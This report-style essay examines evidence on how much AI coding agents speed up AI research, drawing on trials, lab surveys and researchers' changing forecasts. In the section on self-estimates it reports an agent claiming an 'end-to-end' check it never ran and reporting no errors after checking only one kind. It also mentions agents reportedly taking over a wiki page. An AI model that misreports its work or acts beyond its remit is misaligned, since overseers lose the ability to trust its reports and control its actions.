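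The estimates are rough. For the median pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so a day that Epoch AI puts at 24 hours might have had only half that. Dividing the hours evenly among days could also mislead, because if someone works on a change for three days but commits it only on the last, all the hours are counted on that day. Problems like these probably affect early and late quarters in much the same way, so the trend is more believable than the levels.

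People with agents build things they would never have built by hand, and the resulting bias may well grow over time. Epoch AI therefore treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, and adds that longer or more complex contributions aren't necessarily more valuable. The study also covers engineers building a software product, whose work is only part of what an AI researcher does. It is good evidence that some of these engineers now have days when they produce more than they could without AI, but much weaker evidence about how fast research is moving.

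### How far to trust the labs' own figures

Epoch AI could do this study because the Codex repository is public. Most code at the labs is private, so outsiders rely on figures from companies that sell coding agents and want to impress investors. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its 80% figure while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. The Next Web makes a similar point about OpenAI, which raised $122 billion in 2026 and justifies its spending on computing power partly with claims about AI coding.

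Pressure inside a company to use AI can also raise the share. According to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Google has in some cases tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews, which gives staff a reason to use AI even where it doesn't help. Anthropic says that it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. A high share also doesn't mean that staff are satisfied with the tools. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes employees joking that AI is bad at coding and makes their jobs harder, though memes are weak evidence of how common that view is.

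The labs also publish findings that are unfavourable to them. Anthropic calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and it reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than people's as recently as late 2025. It also checked one of its more impressive results, that in research sessions where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, an AI judge preferred the next step proposed by Anthropic's best model to the researcher's 64% of the time. In sessions where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. OpenAI disclosed how often people still had to step in to help its agents on longer tasks.

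Labs don't always benefit from exaggerating, either. In April 2026 Anthropic stated that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa treats a doubling as a threshold in Anthropic's own safety assessment. If crossing it would have awkward consequences for the company, Anthropic has a reason to report a low number. Kwa also notes that the method behind the statement is not public.

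Companies therefore seem unlikely to invent figures outright. The bigger risk is that they choose flattering measures, explain them vaguely and say nothing about the rest. For example, anyone who heard only the first sentence of Amodei's 2025 remarks would have come away with a figure far above Redwood Research's estimate. Omissions are harder to spot than vague explanations. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) mentions evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it. This emerged in the same week that OpenAI published its detailed report on research acceleration.

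OpenAI argues that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards AI that improves itself. According to Kahn, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants the labs' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors and government agencies enforcing them. A legal duty would stop a lab from dropping a measure once it became embarrassing, and a shared definition would make the labs' figures comparable. The main danger is that companies would game whatever measure the law required, and the share of AI-written code is especially easy to raise. Auditors would learn more from the internal records that Kwa thinks could settle some of the open questions, such as whether AI uses more lines for the same job and how much of the new code anyone needed.

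## How well do people judge their own gains from AI?

Engineers can count the lines their agents wrote, but to say how much faster agents make them, they have to estimate how long each task would have taken by hand. Much of the evidence about speed inside the labs consists of such estimates. METR knows of only one study that has compared people's estimates with a measured effect for the same people and tasks. In that study, experienced developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

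### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers for METR between February and June 2025. Each worked on an open-source project they already knew well. They had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

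Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and models from Anthropic that were among the best at the time. On the other tasks, they could use no generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes after a colleague's review. Because they listed the tasks before the coin flip, access to AI couldn't distort the result by changing which tasks they chose.

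The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The table compares the measured effect with what people expected or believed.

| Source of the figure | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
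| Measured effect | 19% more |

For a task that would take 100 minutes by hand, developers thought they needed 80 minutes with AI, but they actually needed 119. With only 16 developers, the measured effect is uncertain, and its confidence interval runs from 2% more time to 39% more. But even the low end of that range is 22 percentage points above the developers' own estimate of 20% less time.

They could tell long tasks from short ones, even though they got the direction of AI's effect wrong. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it (1 would be a perfect correlation).

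Personal experience helped a little. The developers' forecasts were less wrong than those of the outside experts, some of whom worked at frontier labs. Their estimate after the study was closer to the truth than their forecasts before it, but only by four percentage points, and the forecasts had been off by 43. Developers who had used Cursor before the study were slowed about as much as those who hadn't. But none of them had anything like the experience of someone who runs agents all day, so the trial can't show whether much heavier use would have corrected the mistake.

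The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to other settings, since AI seemed to help least where developers knew the code best. They also expected more reliable models to do better even in the setting they studied. The gap between what developers believed and what the study measured matters more to forecasters in late 2026, because they still rely on people's own estimates.

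### The follow-up, and the developers who would not take part

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the 47 new developers was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

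METR writes these results as speedups of "-18%" and "-4%", which are easy to misread as slowdowns. The original group's estimate had changed from a slowdown to a speedup, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes it as essentially unchanged.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than these figures, because the study missed many of the developers and tasks that AI would have sped up most. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

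A trial can miss a large effect if developers hold back even a few tasks that AI would speed up a lot. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason. Some developers tended not to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

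Task times were also hard to measure because developers who used agents often worked on something unrelated while they waited. If an agent runs for an hour while its user fixes another bug, the user could record that hour under the first task, the second or both. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for people who run several agents at once, and these are the people whose gains matter most for research automation.

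METR concluded that developers were probably getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much more. The refusals show that developers value AI highly, but not that it makes them faster, since 69% of the developers in the first trial kept using Cursor afterwards even though AI had slowed the group down.

### What 349 technical workers reported

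Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported a speed gain of 3x. METR asked about value gain in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR suspects that people usually report speed gains when asked about productivity, so a survey that doesn't separate speed from value will probably overstate the gain in value.

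Answers about value depended a lot on the wording. One question asked how many months the respondent would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another asked what fraction of that value depended on AI or would have remained without it. METR designed the two questions to give matching answers, so someone who would have needed two months should also say that they would have produced about half as much value in one month without AI. The answers differed noticeably, which suggests that many people have no firm number in mind.

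In METR's survey, the median respondent put the value gain from AI at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what the developers in the first trial believed around then, when AI was slowing them down. The survey covers other people and other kinds of work, so 1.3x may be right for them, but a year of hindsight doesn't seem to have lowered people's estimates for that period.

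Reported gains were higher among people who used AI more, had more experience with it, or worked at startups. Agents may help these people more, or people who believe in large gains may use agents more. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group. METR offers several possible reasons:

- They know about the 2025 trial and have corrected their estimates towards the truth.
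- They know about the trial and have corrected too far.
- They do different work from the other respondents.
- They have less freedom to move to tasks where AI adds a lot of value.

METR leans weakly towards the first. Researchers could test whether knowing about the trial lowers people's estimates by telling a random half of the respondents in a future survey about it before asking any questions. This would not show whether the lower estimates are more accurate.

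The sample is also a weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, while the share was far higher among its own staff and their contacts. People who complete a long survey about AI have probably thought about it more than most, and may have unusual views. METR paid about 70% of respondents, which may have attracted some people with less interest in the subject.

METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could see, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions didn't match what it thought agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. It knew too little about the remaining two to judge. An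 average is less affected by such claims than a single anecdote is, but forecasters often hear impressive anecdotes from heavy users instead.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 28% and 20% a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, so people still supervised Claude closely.

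These figures could easily be too high. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* begins by asking for the respondent's name and relies on people's memories of how they worked 12 months earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product, and that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond. Of the 207 people it messaged directly, 31% took part. The rest of the sample came from posts in the company's chat channels.

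Anthropic sees some support for the estimates in its records, since engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day after the company adopted Claude Code. But people can also merge more pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces or doing more small jobs. Staff estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude.

The developers in METR's trial could choose not to use AI when they thought it wouldn't help, but they still used it in ways that slowed them down. They were working on large, familiar codebases where much of the necessary knowledge was unwritten. Anthropic's staff say they avoid giving Claude tasks like these, and they may be better at choosing what to delegate. A survey can't confirm this, because it relies on their own judgement of when Claude helps.

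Since then, Anthropic has polled staff for some of its system cards, the documents it publishes about the abilities and risks of new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, 16 people estimated gains of 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5x. These figures come from a comment on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by Redwood Research. Because the sample is so small, leaving out the 700% answer lowers the mean to about 115%.

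In April, Anthropic reported an average gain of about 4x from Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI. According to METR, the figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people. The average was a geometric mean, which limits the effect of very high answers. For example, the geometric mean of 2x and 8x is 4x, while the ordinary mean is 5x. The two polls used different averages and samples of very different sizes, so comparing them isn't a reliable way to measure how much the gain grew between the two models.

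Redwood Research points out that it isn't clear what "4x" means. On the most straightforward reading, Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but could somehow do four hours of work in every hour. This is a very strong claim about value. Someone might also answer "4x" because they save three quarters of the time on the tasks they give to Claude, which is a much weaker claim.

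Anthropic took the 4x figure seriously and said it fitted the company's own experience of the model. But it put the gain in progress below 2x, partly because research also needs computing power. It had also followed up several early claims that the model had independently made a major research contribution, and found that each contribution was real but either smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

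In a separate survey of 18 Anthropic staff, one thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would also fall if it discussed the question with respondents, because that had happened with the previous model.

By June, Anthropic believed AI was meaningfully speeding up its work, mainly in engineering rather than research judgement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 put the effect well short of a lasting doubling in the company's overall pace of progress. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 included an assessment by METR, which suspected that the 4x estimates from April had been too high but had not tried to produce a better figure.

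### Asking a model to estimate the time saved

A researcher at METR tried to estimate time savings from records of people's work instead of relying on their own estimates. Seven of METR's technical staff supplied 5,305 transcripts of their Claude Code sessions from January 2026. An AI judge read summaries of the transcripts and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts by hand. The researcher divided these estimates by the time each person had spent and found time savings of about 1.5x to 13x. The person with the largest saving had more than two agents running on average, while the others mostly had one.

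The researcher calls these figures a "soft upper bound" on each person's real gain, for several reasons. The transcripts cover only delegated tasks, which people choose partly because they expect AI to do well on them. Someone who works with Claude Code for four hours at 4x and spends the other four hours in meetings gains only 2.5x over the day. The figures also include work that people would never have done by hand, as in Epoch AI's study of Codex. One person said this was true of about three and a half of eight pull requests, which made up 47% of the estimated time by hand.

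The judge also tended to guess high, giving a longer time than staff did in most of the 34 cases where staff made their own estimates. Its estimates were for a generic experienced engineer, whereas staff usually work in their own specialities and would have been quicker.

The study may inflate the savings further because it counted human time only in ten-minute windows in which the person typed a message. Someone who sent a request and then let the agent run for half an hour might have only ten minutes counted. This is reasonable if they did something else useful in that time, but not if they just watched the agent.

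For a few days, several of the staff also estimated their own time savings on these tasks, and all of their estimates were lower than the study's. This isn't good evidence that people now underestimate their gains, because the study's estimates were a model's guesses and probably too high. METR's staff also knew about the 2025 trial, in which people had overestimated their gains.

### Why self-estimates go wrong

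The most basic problem is that people have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, and their guesses probably get worse as working that way becomes less familiar. One developer in METR's follow-up compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. To someone used to AI, working without it may feel slower than it is.

People may also confuse less effort with less time. One developer told Becker and colleagues that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another hadn't really thought about some of the problems, although a third developer noticed no difference. An hour of watching an agent can be much less tiring than an hour of debugging. Anthropic's staff said that 44% of their Claude-assisted work was on tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. Avoiding dull work is a good reason to keep using an agent, but it doesn't speed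 up research unless people use the energy they save.

Waiting and repairs are easy to overlook because they come in small pieces. Screen recordings from the 2025 trial show that developers spent less time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They used some of that time to write prompts, check the AI's work and wait for it, and their screens were idle slightly more often. Waiting took about 4% of their time and checking and cleaning up about 9%, which together would come to about 15 minutes of a 119-minute task. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem before giving up and doing it without help.

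Some of the repair work falls on other people. *Vibe Coding* describes data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, which analyses software teams' work. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. These measures may have started from low levels, so their faster growth doesn't mean that the harm outweighed the benefits. But developers who don't see the extra review time will leave it out when they estimate their own gains.

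A self-estimate of speed can also be accurate and still mislead about the value gained, because people take on low-value work once AI makes it quick. METR calls these jobs "Cadillac tasks", and a few hours of them can account for most of the estimate. If an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and gains no speed on the rest of the work, the speed gain for the week is 0.9 + (0.1 × 30), or 3.9x. METR expected many cases like this in its survey, and was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger.

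### Do the errors of 2025 carry over to current agents?

Today's estimates can't be corrected by simply subtracting the trial's result, because the developers' error can be described in two ways that have very different implications for larger gains, as the table shows. As a ratio, the developers believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when the real figure was 0.84, so their estimate was about 1.5 times the real figure. In terms of time, they underestimated how long a task took with AI by 39% of the time it would have taken by hand.

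| Self-reported speed gain | True gain if reports are 1.5 times too high | True gain if people miss time equal to 39% of the task by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.0x | 0.9x |
| 3x | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| 4x | 2.7x | 1.6x |
| 10x | 6.7x | 2.0x |

The last column is hard to believe for the largest gains. For it to be right, someone who thinks an agent helped them finish a 20-hour task in two hours would have to have overlooked almost eight more hours of work. People rarely lose track of that much time within one day. So as agents improve, someone who reports a large speed gain is less likely to have been slowed down. The size of the gain is still very uncertain, and even a constant 1.5-fold error would matter to a forecaster.

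The errors could also grow. Even with better models, people don't see how long a task would have taken by hand, and many engineers have done little of this work themselves recently. The more agents someone runs in parallel, the harder it is to keep track of the time each job takes. As more kinds of work come to require little effort, Cadillac tasks can take up a larger part of the week.

Agents can also mislead their users directly. In one session Anthropic described, Claude Mythos 5 changed a reporting tool and said it had checked the result "end-to-end", but it hadn't run the tool. The user tried it immediately and it failed. In another, Claude monitored a software release and reported no sign of errors, but it had checked for only one kind, and many errors of other kinds were accumulating. Someone who relies on such a message will count the task as finished and may not count the repair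 as part of it. Anthropic chose these cases as examples of the model's failures, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

Only a new comparison between people's estimates and measured times could show how large the error is now. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and assigning AI by developer instead of by task. Asking participants to estimate their gains before they saw the results would add little to the cost, most of which comes from the work done without AI. At $150 an hour, a task that takes two hours with an agent and 20 without one costs $300 to observe with the agent and $3,000 without it.

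## Does heavier use lead researchers to expect earlier automation?

Heavier use probably does lead some researchers to expect earlier automation, but nobody has measured by how much. Lab researchers use coding agents far more than academics and more often see a clear path to research automation. But their views could also differ because labs attract different people, encourage them to say different things and give them earlier access to information. Individual researchers' accounts suggest that using agents can change a forecast, though one of the best-known researchers initially thought automation was further away after using them.

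### Whom Field and colleagues interviewed

The most direct evidence on how lab researchers and academics differ comes from interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, and nine were academics (three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students). Of the other five, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

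Field and colleagues found seven of the 25 participants by searching Google Scholar for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" (AI repeatedly improving AI). They found eight through workshops at two machine learning conferences, and ten through recommendations and contacts at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which should have widened the range of views. Even so, academics who publish on self-improving AI, or who agree to spend an hour discussing it, have probably thought about it more than most of their colleagues. The gap between typical lab researchers and typical academics could therefore be quite different from the gap in this sample.

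To compare the groups, Field and colleagues had Claude sort the participants' answers into categories. Claude read one anonymised transcript at a time and could answer "unsure". The paper's example prompt, for a question about whether labs will release their best models, also includes the type of organisation the participant works for. The other questions used similar prompts. If the prompt about the path to automation also included the type of employer, Claude may have read an ambiguous answer as more optimistic because it came from someone at a lab. Field also developed the themes alone, so they can't be compared with a second person's reading.

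*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 12 of the 21 participants who gave a clear answer about the path to automated AI research expected current trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human researchers. Most current lab researchers saw a clear path, while former lab researchers had mixed views. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles.

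With groups this small, chance could produce a fairly large gap. Suppose six of the seven lab researchers and three of the nine academics had seen a clear path. If employer made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 5% of the time.

A researcher can also see obstacles and still expect a lot of automation soon. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, but expected AI to find ways of making pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) significantly more efficient within a year or two. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

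### What participants said about first-hand experience

Participant 10 thought the main reason for the labs' outlook was "just having first-person experience of how fast things have gone". The participant said people at the labs remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and the arguments made then that later proved false.

Participant 10 says directly that experience shapes views in the labs, but is referring to the experience of watching models improve and sceptical predictions fail. A lab manager who had never used a coding agent would have that experience too. Participant 10 had also left the labs by the time of the interview, and so was explaining the beliefs of former colleagues.

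None of the 14 planned questions asked participants how much they used coding agents. Some participants mentioned the tools unprompted, including a lab researcher who expected something like Claude Code that would "add 5x" to their coding speed. The interviews can therefore be used to compare lab researchers with academics, but not heavy users with light users. The interviews also took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI's researchers used agents far less than they do now.

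Some academics were as confident about automation as anyone at a lab. Participant 12, a professor in China, expected that people would eventually become the bottleneck and that companies would then try to remove them "by all means". Participant 13, also a professor, saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. Participant 13 reasoned from computing power and AI's ability to search through a huge number of choices about how to build and train a model, and doesn't mention any personal experience of agents in the published quotation.

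### Other reasons why labs and universities might disagree

Participants offered several explanations of their own for the split. The table sets them beside the idea that use itself changes forecasts.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Using agents changes forecasts | Academics who use agents heavily expect automation earlier than similar colleagues, and began to do so after they started | None, because no question covered use |
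| Believers join labs | New recruits expect early automation on their first day | Lab participants say that this happens |
| Lab culture encourages talk of automation | Views move towards colleagues' views after joining, even among staff who rarely use agents | Two lab researchers describe encouragement from the top |
| Academic culture rewards scepticism | Academics forecast earlier dates in private than in public | A professor and a doctoral student describe the pressure |
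| Employees have financial stakes | Staff who own more shares expect automation earlier than similar staff who own fewer | Sceptical participants suggest that labs exaggerate to please investors |
| Insiders see unreleased results | The gap narrows when the results become public | Participants mention being close to the latest progress |

Participants were most specific when they talked about culture. Participant 7, who works at a lab, said that even colleagues who don't believe in very powerful AI discuss these scenarios at work, while academics worry about losing funding if they do. A doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participant 13, the professor who saw no obstacle to automating a student's work, called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia".

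If academics were only hiding what they believed, anonymous interviews should have removed much of the difference. But culture can also change beliefs, since people who discuss research automation every week hear more of the arguments for it. This happened to Field, who found the case for concern about self-improving AI "harder to dismiss" after the 25 interviews with researchers than before them.

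Comparing countries could help separate the effect of culture on forecasts from the effect of using agents. Participant 12 said that Chinese AI companies concentrate on applications and making money, and that people in China think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away. If engineers at those companies use agents as much as American engineers do, culture must explain a good part of the American labs' outlook. However, Participant 12's account is one professor's impression, and Field and colleagues call their international evidence speculative.

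The four former lab researchers have had much of the same experience as current staff, but no longer hear the internal discussions or see the unreleased results. Their mixed views could mean that sceptics are more likely to leave, or that people become less confident after leaving, but four people are too few to tell.

Financial stakes could push forecasts earlier or later. An employee with shares has a reason to believe the company's technology will succeed, but an employee whose job is at risk has a reason to hope it won't succeed too soon. Participant 12 worried that companies would need fewer researchers and that "you become irrelevant". Anonymity removes most of the incentive to impress investors, though it doesn't prevent wishful thinking.

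The explanation based on unreleased results is the easiest to test without giving anyone new tools. In June 2026 Anthropic published what it called "previously unreported data" on how AI was speeding up its work. If private information explains the gap, academics who read the report should have moved towards the labs' view even if they used agents no more than before. Giving the same academics a short survey before and after publication could have tested this.

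These explanations can also reinforce one another. Being impressed by a coding agent may lead someone to apply to a lab, where they then use agents more, talk to more people who expect automation soon, and see results early. If so, using agents partly determines who joins labs, and comparing people who have already joined can't show how much each step contributed.

### What Anthropic's survey of its users adds

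Anthropic has since linked people's expectations to records of their AI use. It launched its Economic Index Survey in April 2026 and matched the answers to respondents' usage from mid-May to early June. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 respondents. Anthropic asked them what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, and what share it would be able to do in 12 months.

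The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that about 33% of respondents thought AI could do 30–60% of their tasks today, 14% said 60–90%, and around 4% chose the top band. About half of respondents therefore put the share at 30% or more, which is a weaker result than the headline. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year, about twice the share who thought it already could.

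People who handed Claude whole tasks with little further input gave higher answers for both today and next year, as did people who ran more of their sessions in Claude Code. This is what we would expect if use leads people to forecast earlier automation.

But Anthropic found that expectations about the pace of progress were "strikingly uniform". The increase people expected over the year barely varied with occupation, national income or years of experience, and a software engineer and a construction manager expected roughly the same increase. Heavy use therefore seems to go more with a higher estimate of what AI can already do than with a belief that AI is improving faster.

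A higher estimate of what AI can do now is enough to make a researcher's forecast earlier. Suppose two researchers both expect AI to take on another 15% of their tasks each year. If one thinks it can do 60% now and the other thinks 30%, the first will expect it to reach 90% in two years and the second in four.

Anthropic acknowledges that causation could run in either direction. People who delegate whole tasks see what AI can finish alone, but people who already believe it can do their work are more willing to delegate. Heavier users also reported larger gains in METR's survey, which left the same question open. In a related result, Anthropic found that people who delegate more are more optimistic about their pay and job prospects, and accounting for how long they had used Claude.ai made little difference. But time since signing up is a crude measure of enthusiasm, since a new user can believe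 in AI more strongly than a long-time user.

The survey has further limits as evidence about researchers:

- About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, but Anthropic doesn't report AI researchers separately.
- Everyone in the sample already used Claude fairly regularly, so the survey can't show what happens when a non-user starts.
- Respondents judged their own tasks. A researcher could expect AI to do 90% of them next year and still think that the remaining 10% will keep people in charge of research for decades.

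People with at least 15 years of experience also put AI's current share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. They were especially likely to name building trust and managing people as things AI can't do. A professor who supervises students and an engineer who writes code all day might therefore disagree even if they used agents the same amount.

### Karpathy's reversal

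Individual accounts can show whether the experience or the change of view came first. The best-documented account is from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla. In October 2025 he was working independently and had just released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small version of ChatGPT.

In an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy said that coding agents had been "not net useful" for the project. He had written a custom routine for synchronizing eight processors, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added unnecessary code and used outdated commands. Patel suggested that this weakness with unusual code was relevant to whether AI would soon automate AI research. Karpathy agreed, saying "you're getting at why my timelines are a bit longer."

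Andrej Karpathy went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80% to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In February, he wrote that agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). By March, he had hardly typed a line of code since the change, Fortune (2026) reported.

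Karpathy then tried agents on research. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model in two days and found 20 changes that sped up its training. Applied to a somewhat larger model, the changes cut training time by 11%. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, an agent found adjustments in one night that Karpathy had missed in months of tuning the setup by hand.

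Karpathy concluded that every frontier lab would do this and that people would "(optionally) contribute on the edges". He admitted that it would be much more complex at a lab, since this experiment involved only 630 lines of code, but called the remaining work "just engineering". He recommended taking people out of the loop where results are easy to measure, but expected AI to remain worse at anything "softer".

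In May Karpathy joined Anthropic, where his job includes starting a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). His view had changed months earlier, so neither Anthropic's culture nor an employee's stake in the company can have caused the change. His case also shows that experience can influence who works on research automation, because he took the job after his own experiments had made such automation look achievable.

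It is still hard to say how much of the change came from using agents. Better models gave Karpathy a reason both to use agents more and to expect more from them, and someone who only read about the new models might have changed their mind too. Karpathy also didn't put a date on research automation in these statements, so they show the direction of the change but not its size. They do show that use can move a forecast either way, depending on how well the agents do.

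### Heavy use without a forecast of full automation

Tim Dettmers, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became a heavy user and remained sceptical. In a January post, *Use Agents or Be Left Behind*, Dettmers (2026) describes spending eight months and hundreds of hours with Claude Code, mostly on writing. A blog post that used to take days took about three hours, and a four-page grant proposal took about an hour and a half. He thought agents should write more than 90% of code and text, and that people who didn't use them would be left behind.

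A month earlier, Dettmers had published the post *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. Dettmers says AI also wrote more than 95% of that post's text.

Some of this scepticism comes from trying to automate things and failing. Dettmers spent over 100 hours building an agent system for email, then timed it against ordinary Gmail and found Gmail faster. The system could sort messages and draft replies, but Dettmers still had to read and correct the drafts. Another part of the argument doesn't depend on how good agents are, so practice with them wouldn't refute it. Computing power is limited, so even agents that could do everything couldn't do it all at once, and people would want to decide what they did first.

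Dettmers also reports that many friends at frontier labs used to think AI would fully automate software engineering very soon, but had broadly changed their minds over the previous nine months. They had found their own work difficult to automate, and new problems appeared as they used the tools. This account is second-hand and describes opinion before most of the improvements of 2026. But if it is accurate, close experience with the tools made some people at the labs, too, expect automation later.

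In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in March 2026, AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that AI tools were "abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs". He nevertheless expected progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, because adding more agents and computing power to a problem brings more repetition and waste. He disagrees with people who expect an intelligence explosion mostly about what happens after agents become central to research, which nobody has yet experienced.

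These three are not a representative sample, because it makes news when a famous researcher reverses a view within three months, and researchers who use agents every day without changing their forecasts usually have no reason to say so.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could measure the effect of using agents by collecting forecasts from a group, giving a random half of them access to agents, and then asking everyone for the same forecasts again. They might recruit 200 academic machine learning researchers who use agents only occasionally. Each participant would estimate the probability that AI will do the work of AI researchers, under a written definition, by 2028, 2030 and 2035, and would also make some forecasts about the coming year.

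A random 100 would then get training and a budget like a lab researcher's for three months. The other 100 would carry on as before and get the same budget afterwards. Everyone would forecast again at the end of the three months. The two groups should start with similar beliefs, colleagues and financial interests, and would hear the same news about AI, so a clear difference in how far their forecasts moved would be an effect of access.

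The comparison would have to include everyone who got the budget, even those who hardly used it, because the most eager users may also be the most willing to change their minds. The group without the budget should be allowed to keep using the tools they already have. Otherwise many might refuse to take part, as happened in METR's follow-up trial.

A third group could read the labs' internal figures and watch demonstrations without extra access to agents. If their forecasts changed as much as those of the people with agents, information would matter more than practice, and academics could get most of the benefit by reading.

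If changes in people's forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an experiment with 100 people in each group could reliably detect an average effect of about eight points. At $600 per person per day, the median at OpenAI in mid-August, 60 working days of access for 100 people would cost $3.6 million at list prices. A lab could provide the access for less, but someone independent should collect the forecasts, since people may want to please a company that has given them free tools.

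A weaker version of this experiment would cost almost nothing extra. If more researchers apply for OpenAI's ChatGPT grants than it can accept, OpenAI could choose recipients by lottery and survey both the winners and the losers. A standard subscription wouldn't let recipients use the tools as heavily as lab researchers do, so a small effect would be weak evidence about the effect of much heavier use.

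The full study would also show how much of the difference between lab and university researchers' forecasts could be explained by their use of coding agents. Suppose lab researchers give a 50% chance of research automation by 2030 and academics give 20%. If three months of heavy use raised the academics' estimate to 30%, use would account for about a third of the difference. The forecasts about the coming year would show whether the new users had become more accurate or had only come to expect automation earlier.

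## How much does faster individual work speed up AI research as a whole?

Faster individual work speeds up AI research by less than it speeds up the individual, because some parts of research stay slow and experiments need computing power as well as people. Estimates from 2026 of how much AI tools speed up AI progress range from about 15% faster to twice as fast. Researchers disagree mostly about how much the slow parts limit everything else.

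### When only part of the work gets faster

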